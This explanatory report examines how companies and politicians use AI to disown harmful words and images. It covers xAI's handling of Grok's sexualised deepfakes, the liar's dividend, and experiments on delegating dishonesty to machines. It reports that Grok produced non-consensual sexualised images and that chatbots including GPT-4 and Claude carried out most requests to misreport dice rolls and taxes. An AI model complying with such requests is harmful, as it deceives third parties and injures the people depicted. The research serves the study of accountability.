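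The reporters had some excuse for the confusion, because xAI had posted its genuine apology of July 2025 on Grok's account. Maginative had to tell readers that the apology appeared to be an official statement and not AI-generated text. A company makes this mistake more likely when it uses its chatbot's account for its own announcements. Reporters can avoid it by checking whether a post answers a user's request and by asking the company to confirm it.

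xAI neither wrote the January letter nor presented it as a company statement, so strictly speaking it did not use the letter to launder its responsibility. A user and the press made Grok look as if it could take responsibility for the images. xAI only benefited, because readers who believed that Grok had apologised and was fixing the problem had less reason to ask why xAI had not.

### Blaming the users

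X responded officially on Saturday 3 January but did not apologise for Grok's part, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). The safety team said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Musk had already written much the same in reply to someone who posted that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen. New terms of service took effect on 15 January. They made users responsible for the AI content they created, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026).

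Musk expanded on this on 14 January, writing that Grok made images "only according to user requests" and would refuse anything illegal, although "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes have unexpected results. He also said he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok. TechRadar pointed out that nobody had made that charge, since the complaints were about sexualised pictures, whether or not they showed full nudity.

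Users share the blame because they typed the requests, often plainly to humiliate a stranger. But the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the House of Commons that sharing intimate images without consent is an offence "for individuals and for platforms", PoliticsHome reported. The comparison with a pen fails because Grok drew the realistic pictures itself and X, unlike a pen manufacturer, displayed them.

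Users' share of the blame depends on how hard they had to work to get the images, and short, ordinary requests were enough. If only elaborate jailbreaks had worked, "adversarial hacking" would be a fair description, and the company's main duty would be to close the holes quickly. In October 2026, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still made sexualised images even when users stated that the people in them had not consented, so those users weren't tricking the software.

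The company's decisions before anyone typed a request also matter. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and notes that X never mentioned Grok in the three annual risk reports it produced under EU law. Virginia alleges that most major AI developers designed their products to refuse to make sexualised images, whereas xAI marketed a "spicy mode". It also uses as evidence the prompts that xAI began publishing to restore trust after May 2025, alleging that they told Grok to "assume good intent" and that the word "girl" does not necessarily mean someone underage.

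To its credit, X suspended some accounts, according to Lawfare, and limited image generation to paying customers. By 15 January, according to Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Every developer faces users who keep looking for new ways round such restrictions. But promises of a fix become less convincing when the same harm keeps returning. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website.

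### Regulators and courts

In July 2026 xAI took its argument about users to federal court in Texas, where it sued a South Carolina man who it alleged had broken its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over the output of the company's own system. By November xAI had filed at least three such suits. Even if it wins them all, it may still be responsible for its own part, because a user's guilt does not settle whether Grok's safeguards were adequate.

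The Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent protections into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation.

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, Ofcom would concentrate on X's duties to protect people from illegal content and had not yet issued even a provisional finding. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But because of how the law treats chatbots, Ofcom can investigate only what happens on X, not images created with the standalone Grok service. A company that offers the same chatbot in more than one place can therefore fall partly outside a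 regulator's authority.

The European Commission began a similar inquiry on 26 January, asking whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The Commission had still not reached a decision in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule before it had enforced the existing ones. X's risk reports lend some support to that doubt, since requiring a risk assessment does little to restrain a platform that can leave its own chatbot out of it.

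Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and other Musk companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, as calling Grok's weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that such images had no place in Grok and that "the individuals who do it" should face prosecution.

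Virginia's case also alleges that X made false or misleading statements in January when it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, because users could still do this through a separate app and website. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. If it succeeds, X will have to pay for its own statements as well as for what Grok made.

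## How do politicians use AI to disown words and images?

Politicians who disown words or images mostly have to convince voters, whereas a company that disowns its chatbot's words has to convince a court or a regulator. AI helps politicians do this in two opposite ways. They can dismiss a real recording as AI-made, or publish something AI-made and, when people object, call it a joke, a staff member's mistake or somebody else's work.

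### Calling real footage fake

In September 2025 a video of someone throwing black bags out of an upper window of the White House spread online. Officials told reporters that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance while the president was away (Smith, 2025, *Trump says the video of garbage bags*). Hours later a Fox News correspondent showed the video to President Trump, who replied, "No, that's probably AI". He then told reporters that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI" (The Star, *Fake news?*).

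Trump was wrong about the video, but he may have believed what he said. He explained that the windows were bulletproof and sealed, and he had little reason to lie about a contractor's rubbish. His second remark matters more, even if he was half joking, because he described the tactic before there was anything to deny. It also gives listeners a reason to doubt him the next time he calls a recording fake.

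On the same day, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said that a US government video of a strike on a speedboat was "very likely" made with AI, pointing to its "almost cartoonish animation". The Trump administration said the strike had killed 11 people. The Star mentions no independent check of the footage. Ñáñez was using the existence of deepfakes (AI-made video, audio or images of events that never happened) to cast doubt on another government's evidence, not to disown anything of his own.

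Politicians were calling real evidence fake before AI could imitate it well. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said tapes of him insulting women and Black people were "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real. AI makes such denials more plausible. In 2023 Trump said the Lincoln Project, a group that campaigns against him, had used AI in an advertisement showing him stumbling over his words, but the group denied it.

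### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the benefit a liar gets from dismissing a real recording as fake. The liar only needs an audience that knows fakes exist, and doesn't have to make a deepfake or know how to make one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability. A voter sees a recording that has passed a detector, which catches a share *s* of fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine recordings. If a share *p* of all recordings is fake, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that this one is genuine:

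(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)]

The dividend is the chance that a recording is fake even though it passed the detector. Suppose the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 100 of every 1,000 recordings are fake, 20 fakes and 855 genuine recordings pass, so a politician who denies one of them has about a 2% chance of telling the truth. If half of all recordings are fake, that chance rises to about 17%, though the politician has done nothing differently.

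One remedy is for cameras to attach a digital signature that a forger can't copy. Nobody could then plausibly deny a signed recording, but unsigned ones would become easier to deny. In the example with 100 fakes, if nine in ten genuine recordings carried signatures, about 86 unsigned genuine recordings and the same 20 fakes would get past the detector. About 19% of the unsigned recordings that passed would then be fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a penalty for not signing. But the penalty may fall on a bystander whose phone is too old to sign recordings, while the politician in the video benefits.

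### Does the lie work?

The formula describes a voter who weighs evidence and wants to know the truth. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested what real people do, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office. In three of the experiments, everyone read about the scandal. In the other two, some people read a transcript and others watched the video.

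The researchers then showed participants a response they had written for the politician. In four of the experiments, the politician either stayed silent or falsely claimed misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants said how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

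Both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. Across the four experiments, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. Political psychologists consider an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal without a response from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed, though on average they only moved from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing.

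The lie failed against video in three out of four tests. It worked in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that this was because partisan feeling was running high, or because more people knew about deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. The comparison between text and video is slightly uneven. Politicians in the text version only had to deny a story, whereas those in the video version claimed that someone had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe.

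The remaining experiment compared the false appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead of 0.06 over the plain denial could be due to chance. This weakens the idea that deepfakes have given politicians a new power, since they may be getting much the same benefit that liars have always got from saying "I didn't do it". However, Schiff and colleagues point out that distrust of the news may have made plain denials more effective too, which their experiment could not test.

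It is also unclear how many people believed the lie. In the fifth experiment, which used the most direct question about belief, 44% of those who saw no response thought the politician had really made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who read a false claim. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no clear change in belief, even though support rose. Some voters may reward a politician for fighting back, whether or not they believe the claim.

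Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again because they thought the earlier result was premature. Half of the earlier clips had been somewhat familiar to participants, and familiar things seem truer. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians with slurred speech, and told them that the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

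Both politicians were rated much better leaders when they lied than when they apologized. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one scored 4.39 after the lie and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. People who read the lie were also more likely to think the video was manipulated, but this explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores.

The rest may have more to do with the apology than with the lie. An apology concedes the misconduct, which would lower anyone's opinion of a politician accused of being drunk at work. Grohmann and colleagues didn't test how people react when the politician stays silent, so their result does not contradict the earlier finding that calling a video fake is usually no better than saying nothing. It does show why a politician choosing between confessing and calling the video a deepfake might be tempted to lie.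 Their participants also couldn't vote for either politician and had no party loyalty at stake.

In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that opponents had used AI and publicly available samples of his voice to fake a recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how Sudanese social media users reacted. Many replies were distrustful. One user replied that he wasn't important enough for anyone to bother faking his voice. Asking whether anyone had a motive to fake the recording is a crude but sensible way to test his claim.

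There is good evidence that falsely claiming misinformation helps politicians more than staying silent when a scandal is reported only in text. The evidence for video is mixed and dates from before AI-made footage became routine in American campaigns. If voters now expect more fakes, the same lie should be easier to believe, but neither set of experiments can show by how much.

### "The memes will continue"

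A politician who publishes AI-made material has a different problem, because the account usually shows who published it. Any excuse therefore has to be about what the post meant or which person actually posted it.

In January 2026 the account of Kristi Noem, then the US homeland security secretary, posted a picture of civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong being arrested. The official White House account then posted a version altered to show Levy Armstrong in tears. When critics objected, the deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote that the "memes will continue", according to *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026).

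Dorr did not deny that the White House had posted the picture. Calling it a meme implies that nobody should have taken it as a statement of fact, so there is nothing to defend or correct. That is a fair answer for the many cartoons the White House had posted, but this was a realistic picture of a real arrest, from a government account, and it gave a false impression of how a named woman had behaved. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Huamani that the word "meme" was presumably meant to shield the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media. Even if the picture was intended as a joke, it misleads the many viewers who can't recognise it as one. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, said that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the joke but that "your grandparents" might not.

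The following month, the White House gave two excuses in one day. On the night of Thursday 5 February, Trump's Truth Social account posted a video showing Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. OPB's *Obama responds to Trump sharing racist AI video* (2026) identifies it as AI-made. On Friday morning the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said it came from "an internet meme video" with Trump as King of the Jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*, and told reporters to stop the "fake outrage". The clip Trump's account posted showed only the Obamas, as The Pulse of NH's *White House takes down racist video shared by Trump about Obamas* points out.

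After Republicans joined the criticism, the White House deleted the post and said that a staffer had made it "erroneously" (PBS, *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after backlash*). That evening Trump refused to apologise and told reporters, "I didn't make a mistake" (WYSU, *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas*, 2026).

These explanations are hard to reconcile, because a harmless joke isn't an error to blame on anyone. If the post was an error, Leavitt had spent the morning defending something that should never have gone up. The staffer may well have existed, since a person with direct knowledge told Talcott (2026), in *Anger in White House over now-deleted Obamas post*, that Trump hadn't seen the video beforehand and was unhappy about it. But the public can't question an unnamed staffer, and someone had given that person access to the president's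 account. By Ludwig's reasoning, even silence about the post might have counted as endorsement, and the president's press secretary had gone further by defending it.

The Republican Party of Hardin County, Kentucky, had already handled the same meme better. After the party shared it on Facebook in October 2025, the chairman apologised and deleted the post.

Politicians can also let others make the material. Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California in 2026, became better known partly through AI-made videos of himself and his opponents. Fans made many of them, but Pratt shared many on his own pages, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. A candidate who shares a fan's video can truthfully deny that the campaign made it, but not that the campaign helped spread it.

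Candidates are further removed from AI-generated attacks when outside groups publish them. In Texas's 2026 Senate race, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking the Democrat, James Talarico. In one, a lifelike Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". The group did not answer questions from the fact-checkers at PolitiFact. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, stood to gain from the ads but did not have to answer for them. He was, however, answerable for his own campaign's ad, which showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender.

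The clearest recent examples of disowning come from Trump's White House, but Democrats use AI tools too. PolitiFact found candidates of both parties using AI in the Texas primaries. Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor of New York, drew criticism in 2025 for AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani, who beat him in the New York City mayoral race.

### The New Hampshire robocall

One of the best-known political deepfakes in the United States came from a consultant to a Democrat. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call from a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. It told them that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans and to save their votes for November. Caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved.

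Investigators traced the calls to a company in Texas and the telephone carrier that had put them through. Then Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the recording with voice-cloning software for Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who paid him $150. Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the primary. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the calls. Kramer admitted he was behind them and said he had wanted to warn the country about the dangers of AI.

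The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The carrier, Lingo Telecom, agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge, including felony voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

The regulator fined Kramer under a law against displaying false caller ID in order to defraud or cause harm, so the fake number mattered more than the fake voice. At the trial, prosecutors had to prove each part of the election offences beyond reasonable doubt. Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because Biden was not on the ballot and the message never gave his name. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can say which argument succeeded.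 Kramer did not win acquittal by blaming the AI, and the verdict does not mean that someone else was responsible for the calls.

Carpenter's role also shows how AI can make such schemes harder to uncover. The Star observes that a politician can safely blame AI because it "can't leak or file suit". Carpenter, however, talked to a reporter. If a consultant had cloned the voice himself, there would have been one fewer witness, although the telephone records would still have existed.

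### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

Fakes like Kramer's were still unusual in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in that year's campaigns. By 11 October, it had found more than $137 million for the 2026 midterms (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million, citing the journalism organisation Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads.

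The share of ads that did not disclose their use of AI rose during the year. The earliest figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, published in May, and the next from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published in September.

| Count in 2026 | AI-made ads found | Spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
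| May | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% |

The true share may be higher because the researchers found ads by following news reports, watching for AI visuals and searching for AI disclaimers, which made them more likely to catch labelled ads. They say their totals are certainly too low, since it is often hard to tell whether an ad used AI and no federal rule requires a label.

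An ad that doesn't disclose its use of AI isn't necessarily deceptive. The count includes any ad made at least partly with AI, and some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a shot of two people shaking hands. A missing disclaimer also conceals how a campaign made the ad, but not who paid for it. Paxton's campaign released the crayon ad openly, so Talarico knew whom to accuse of lying.

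Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to decide they don't know what to believe and so won't believe anything. If a real and damaging recording of a politician later appeared, the politician would find it easier to persuade these voters that it was fake, even if the politician's own campaign had helped make them suspicious.

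## Are people readier to deceive when a machine does it for them?

Using an intermediary can ease people's guilt as well as shield them from other people's questions. Someone who would be ashamed to tell a lie may still be willing to set up an arrangement that produces one. Years before chatbots were common, economists found that people were similarly more willing to act selfishly through human go-betweens.

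In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another, who has no say. Over repeated rounds, participants either decided themselves or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when a hired agent decided, and in many cases close to nothing. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in that experiment tended to hire whoever gave away the least. By hiring an agent, they could keep nearly all the money without personally refusing to share it.

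### Lying about dice

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments to test whether machines make dishonesty easier in the same way. Several used a standard test of cheating, in which participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

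In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. There were three ways of instructing the program.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
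| Example data | Chose a set of past reports to train the program: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | about 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were very similar. Because the first study assigned people at random, its result can't be explained by dishonest people choosing the machine. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that the level of cheating with a broad goal was well beyond anything the team had seen in this task.

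The 15% figure needs some care, though, because Köbis and colleagues counted only the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial as honest. Anyone who moved it by a single position was classed as a partial cheat, for a gain of about four cents if the positions were evenly spaced. Participants may also have taken the dial as permission to seek profit, since the experimenters supplied it. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" made little difference, but the new labels could have given the same impression. The steady fall in honesty from one method to the next is more convincing than the exact figure for the dial, and it also appeared when the researchers analysed the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into categories.

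Explicit rules also lowered honesty, which the researchers had not expected. Someone who tells a program to report every 1 as a 6 can't claim that it misunderstood. Some people evidently found it easier to write a false rule than to report a false number, perhaps because they had to write the rule only once.

### Getting a lie without asking for one

A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has composed the lie, whereas one who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a wish for more money and left the program to determine which false reports will produce it. In this experiment, the program set a target total according to the dial and then changed rolls at random until the reports added up to it, so the participant could not have known in advance which reports would be false.

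Köbis and colleagues explain the result by saying that people want the money but also want to think of themselves as honest, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to have both. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the research, gave a similar explanation in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. She said that lying damages people's self-image, but that nudging someone else towards a lie may damage it less, especially if that "someone" is a machine.

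People also hinted when they could write instructions in their own words. One participant told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Another, in a tax experiment, wrote more bluntly, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." In the written version of the dice task, participants classed 25% of their own instructions as dishonest, while independent readers classed 40% of them as dishonest. The gap came from requests for partial cheating. Either the writers were reluctant to admit what they meant or the readers saw hints that weren't there, and vague instructions make it hard to tell which.

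Vagueness was a weak excuse in the dice game, because lying was the only way to increase the profit. The imaginary mayoral campaign that told its agent to "get people talking about our rival" has a better excuse, since an agent could do that honestly. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to answer comments without asking, also never had to write an insult. Köbis and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 action against Rytr, an AI writing service that they say turned users' vague guidance into reviews containing specific false claims.

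### Who carries out a dishonest request?

A person who wants a go-between to lie needs one who is willing. In the written dice task, 390 participants each wrote one instruction for a human and one for a chatbot. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants were not significantly more likely to ask the chatbot to cheat than to ask the human.

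However, when told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of human go-betweens obeyed, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Many people gave up their bonus and reported the rolls honestly.

A tax task produced a similar gap. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid the Red Cross a 35% tax on the amount they declared. On average they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. When told to declare nothing, 26% of people obeyed, compared with 61% for GPT-4.

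GPT-4 was as likely as people to be completely honest in the tax task. The full breakdown from Köbis and colleagues shows that both declared all the income in 35% of these cases. But 39% of the human go-betweens declared some of the income, while GPT-4 did so only 4% of the time. So a human go-between may soften a dishonest request as well as refuse it, much as a press officer might tone down an employer's attack on a rival.

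Human scruples are an unreliable safeguard because a principal can look for someone without them. Steve Kramer, for example, found a magician willing to clone Joe Biden's voice. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose a go-between after seeing its past dice reports. Participants preferred dishonest go-betweens, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Hamman and colleagues' participants had similarly preferred selfish go-betweens.

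### Which safeguards worked?

Without any added warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of requests for full cheating in the dice task, and Meta's Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. The researchers then tried three warnings, placing each either in the system prompt or at the end of the participant's own instruction:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate "principles of fairness and integrity", based on values the developers themselves had published;
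- a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest;
- an outright ban on misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances".

Putting the ban at the end of the participant's instruction worked best. This was the only one of the six combinations of warning and position that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from cheating in most cases. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest with any of the warnings. In the tax task, the milder warnings also worked fairly well when they came at the end of the instruction, except with Llama.

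A person who wants a lie won't add a sentence forbidding it, so the deployer would have to insert the ban automatically and know in advance what kind of lie to forbid. That is feasible for a tax program but much harder for an agent that writes a blog, which could say something false about anyone. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not reflect how today's models behave.

Köbis and colleagues also recommend avoiding controls that make it easy for the person giving instructions to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. They suggest always letting people do a task themselves, or making that the default. In both studies with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

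### Do people prefer an AI to a human delegate?

The dice experiments show what people ask a machine to do once they are using one, but not whether they would rather hand a moral decision to a machine than to a person. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this with a choice between two real donations: $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net, or $7 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements for seven children.

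Participants could choose a donation themselves or leave the choice to a delegate, which was either another participant or an AI, depending on their group. The researchers gave no details of how either delegate would decide. They said they would carry out one decision in ten, and that anyone who delegated would not learn the outcome.

In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States totalling 4,843 people, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.32% to the person.

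To test whether people were trying to escape responsibility, Hüholt and Szech told some participants in the second experiment that the donation was only hypothetical. When the money was real, participants delegated to the AI more often (29.74% against 25.92%) but to a person less often (15.93% against 20.67%). Participants with an AI delegate also rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher when the choice was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). Those with a human delegate gave AI the same rating either way. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people talk themselves into trusting the AI to justify delegating. Because it is hard to check how well an AI makes moral decisions, people can believe what suits them.

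The reasons participants gave in the first experiment fit this less well. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, the figures were 4% and 44%. But far more people delegated to the AI than to a human, so those who mentioned responsibility made up about 3% of all participants in each group. Most of the extra delegation to the AI therefore came from people who said they trusted its judgement.

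They may have been sincere, or they may have preferred to give a more respectable reason. Either way, someone who launders responsibility by praising a machine's judgement will probably be more convincing if he has persuaded himself first.

Nobody in these donation experiments deceived anyone or gained money by delegating, so the experiments are better evidence that people want to avoid hard choices than that they want to get away with wrongdoing. Hüholt and Szech cite research by Krügel and colleagues (2023) in which people failed to correct a machine's decision that benefited them. An operator who leaves a useful falsehood online is in a similar position. But delegation can also improve behaviour. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where a group faced a shared risk.

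### From false reports to accusations

False dice reports and false tax declarations are statements, but they are not insults or accusations against a named person. Literature searches found no experiment that measures whether people are readier to insult or falsely accuse someone when an AI writes the words.

Some research deals more directly with personal communication. In *The power to harm*, Gratch and Fast (2022) argue that AI assistants that interview workers or negotiate deals could let people bypass existing checks on harmful conduct. *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) examines leaders' willingness to use AI for communication. In PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, researchers describe the guilt people feel when they sign their name to a heartfelt message written by AI. They feel guilty because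 they are taking credit for words they didn't write, whereas someone laundering responsibility doesn't want credit for the words.

The effect may be weaker for accusations. Cheating at dice costs the experimenters a few cents, but an identifiable person can lose a job or reputation over a false accusation. Many people who would take the money might be unwilling to make the accusation, even through a machine. The models might also refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues note that leading models had strong, though imperfect, safeguards against requests such as generating hate speech.

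On the other hand, an operator who gives an agent a broad goal may never make a request that looks harmful to the model or to himself. False statements about a rival can also vary far more than the results of a die roll, so he can more easily avoid thinking about what the agent will write. And if he is angry with the target, he may not need much encouragement.

An experiment could test this by having one participant take money unfairly from another, then letting the victim describe the culprit to future partners. Some victims would write the description themselves, and others would give an AI or a person either exact wording or a broad goal such as "warn people". The researchers would know what the culprit had done, so they could count false accusations separately from deserved criticism. They would also need to make some of the descriptions public, because victims may be more willing to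 give a vague instruction if they expect an audience to accept it as an excuse.

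## Do audiences blame people less when an AI does the talking?

In experiments, observers usually blame a person less when they think the AI chose the harmful act on its own. They rarely do so when the person explicitly ordered the act or had a job that involved making the decision. Most of these experiments concern harms other than speech, such as theft, unfair loans and bad official decisions, so applying the results to accusations and insults takes some guesswork.

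### Human go-betweens

People were escaping blame by acting through others long before AI. In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which then raised the price, taking some patients' monthly costs from $160 to $1,100. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues based an experiment on this case in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009). Some participants read about a company that raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read about a company that sold the rights to a smaller firm, which then charged $15. Participants rated how unethical the original company's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave it 6.85 when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, although patients paid more after the sale.

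People who saw both versions side by side judged the sale to be worse. Paharia and colleagues conclude that observers don't automatically think about the motives of someone who causes harm indirectly. A comparison might prompt them to, but the public rarely gets one. For example, someone who reads that a campaign's agent invented a bribery story doesn't also read about a campaign that invented the same story itself.

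In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) found that onlookers punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer player when the transaction went through an intermediary. They did so even when the intermediary was completely passive and the poorer player ended up with less.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how far delegating a decision shifts punishment to the delegate. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. One player could divide 20 points equally, give himself and a partner 9 each and the other two 1 each, or let the partner choose between these splits. One of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group. Players who chose the unfair split themselves received 4.27 points of punishment on average. When they delegated and the partner chose it, they received 1.31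 and the partner received 3.96. Players seem to have expected this, because 56% of them delegated when punishment was possible and 17% when it wasn't.

In another version, the player could leave the choice to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Players received 4.64 points of punishment when they chose the unfair split themselves and 2.98 when they left the choice to the die and it picked that split. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the player's punishment by about a third, even though nobody can punish a die, compared with about two-thirds for delegating to a person.

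A go-between probably takes more of the blame if it seems to make a real choice. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013) reports that human go-betweens were punished more even when they could only choose between two unfair outcomes, but not when they could only start a random draw between them. An AI should therefore protect the person behind it well if people think it makes a choice, and less well if they think of it as a random device.

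### The moral crumple zone

Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" in 2016 for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. The human protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, almost all the blame fell on the operators, although the plant had known filter problems and a control panel that gave a poor picture of what was happening inside.

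Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, asked whether an AI could absorb blame for a human, reversing the original idea. The participants were 113 students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. They exchanged messages with an anonymous partner who secretly worked for the researchers and made sure that the two either reached an agreement or failed to. Some pairs used a standard messaging app, and others used Google Allo, which offered "smart replies", short AI-written responses that a user could send with one tap.

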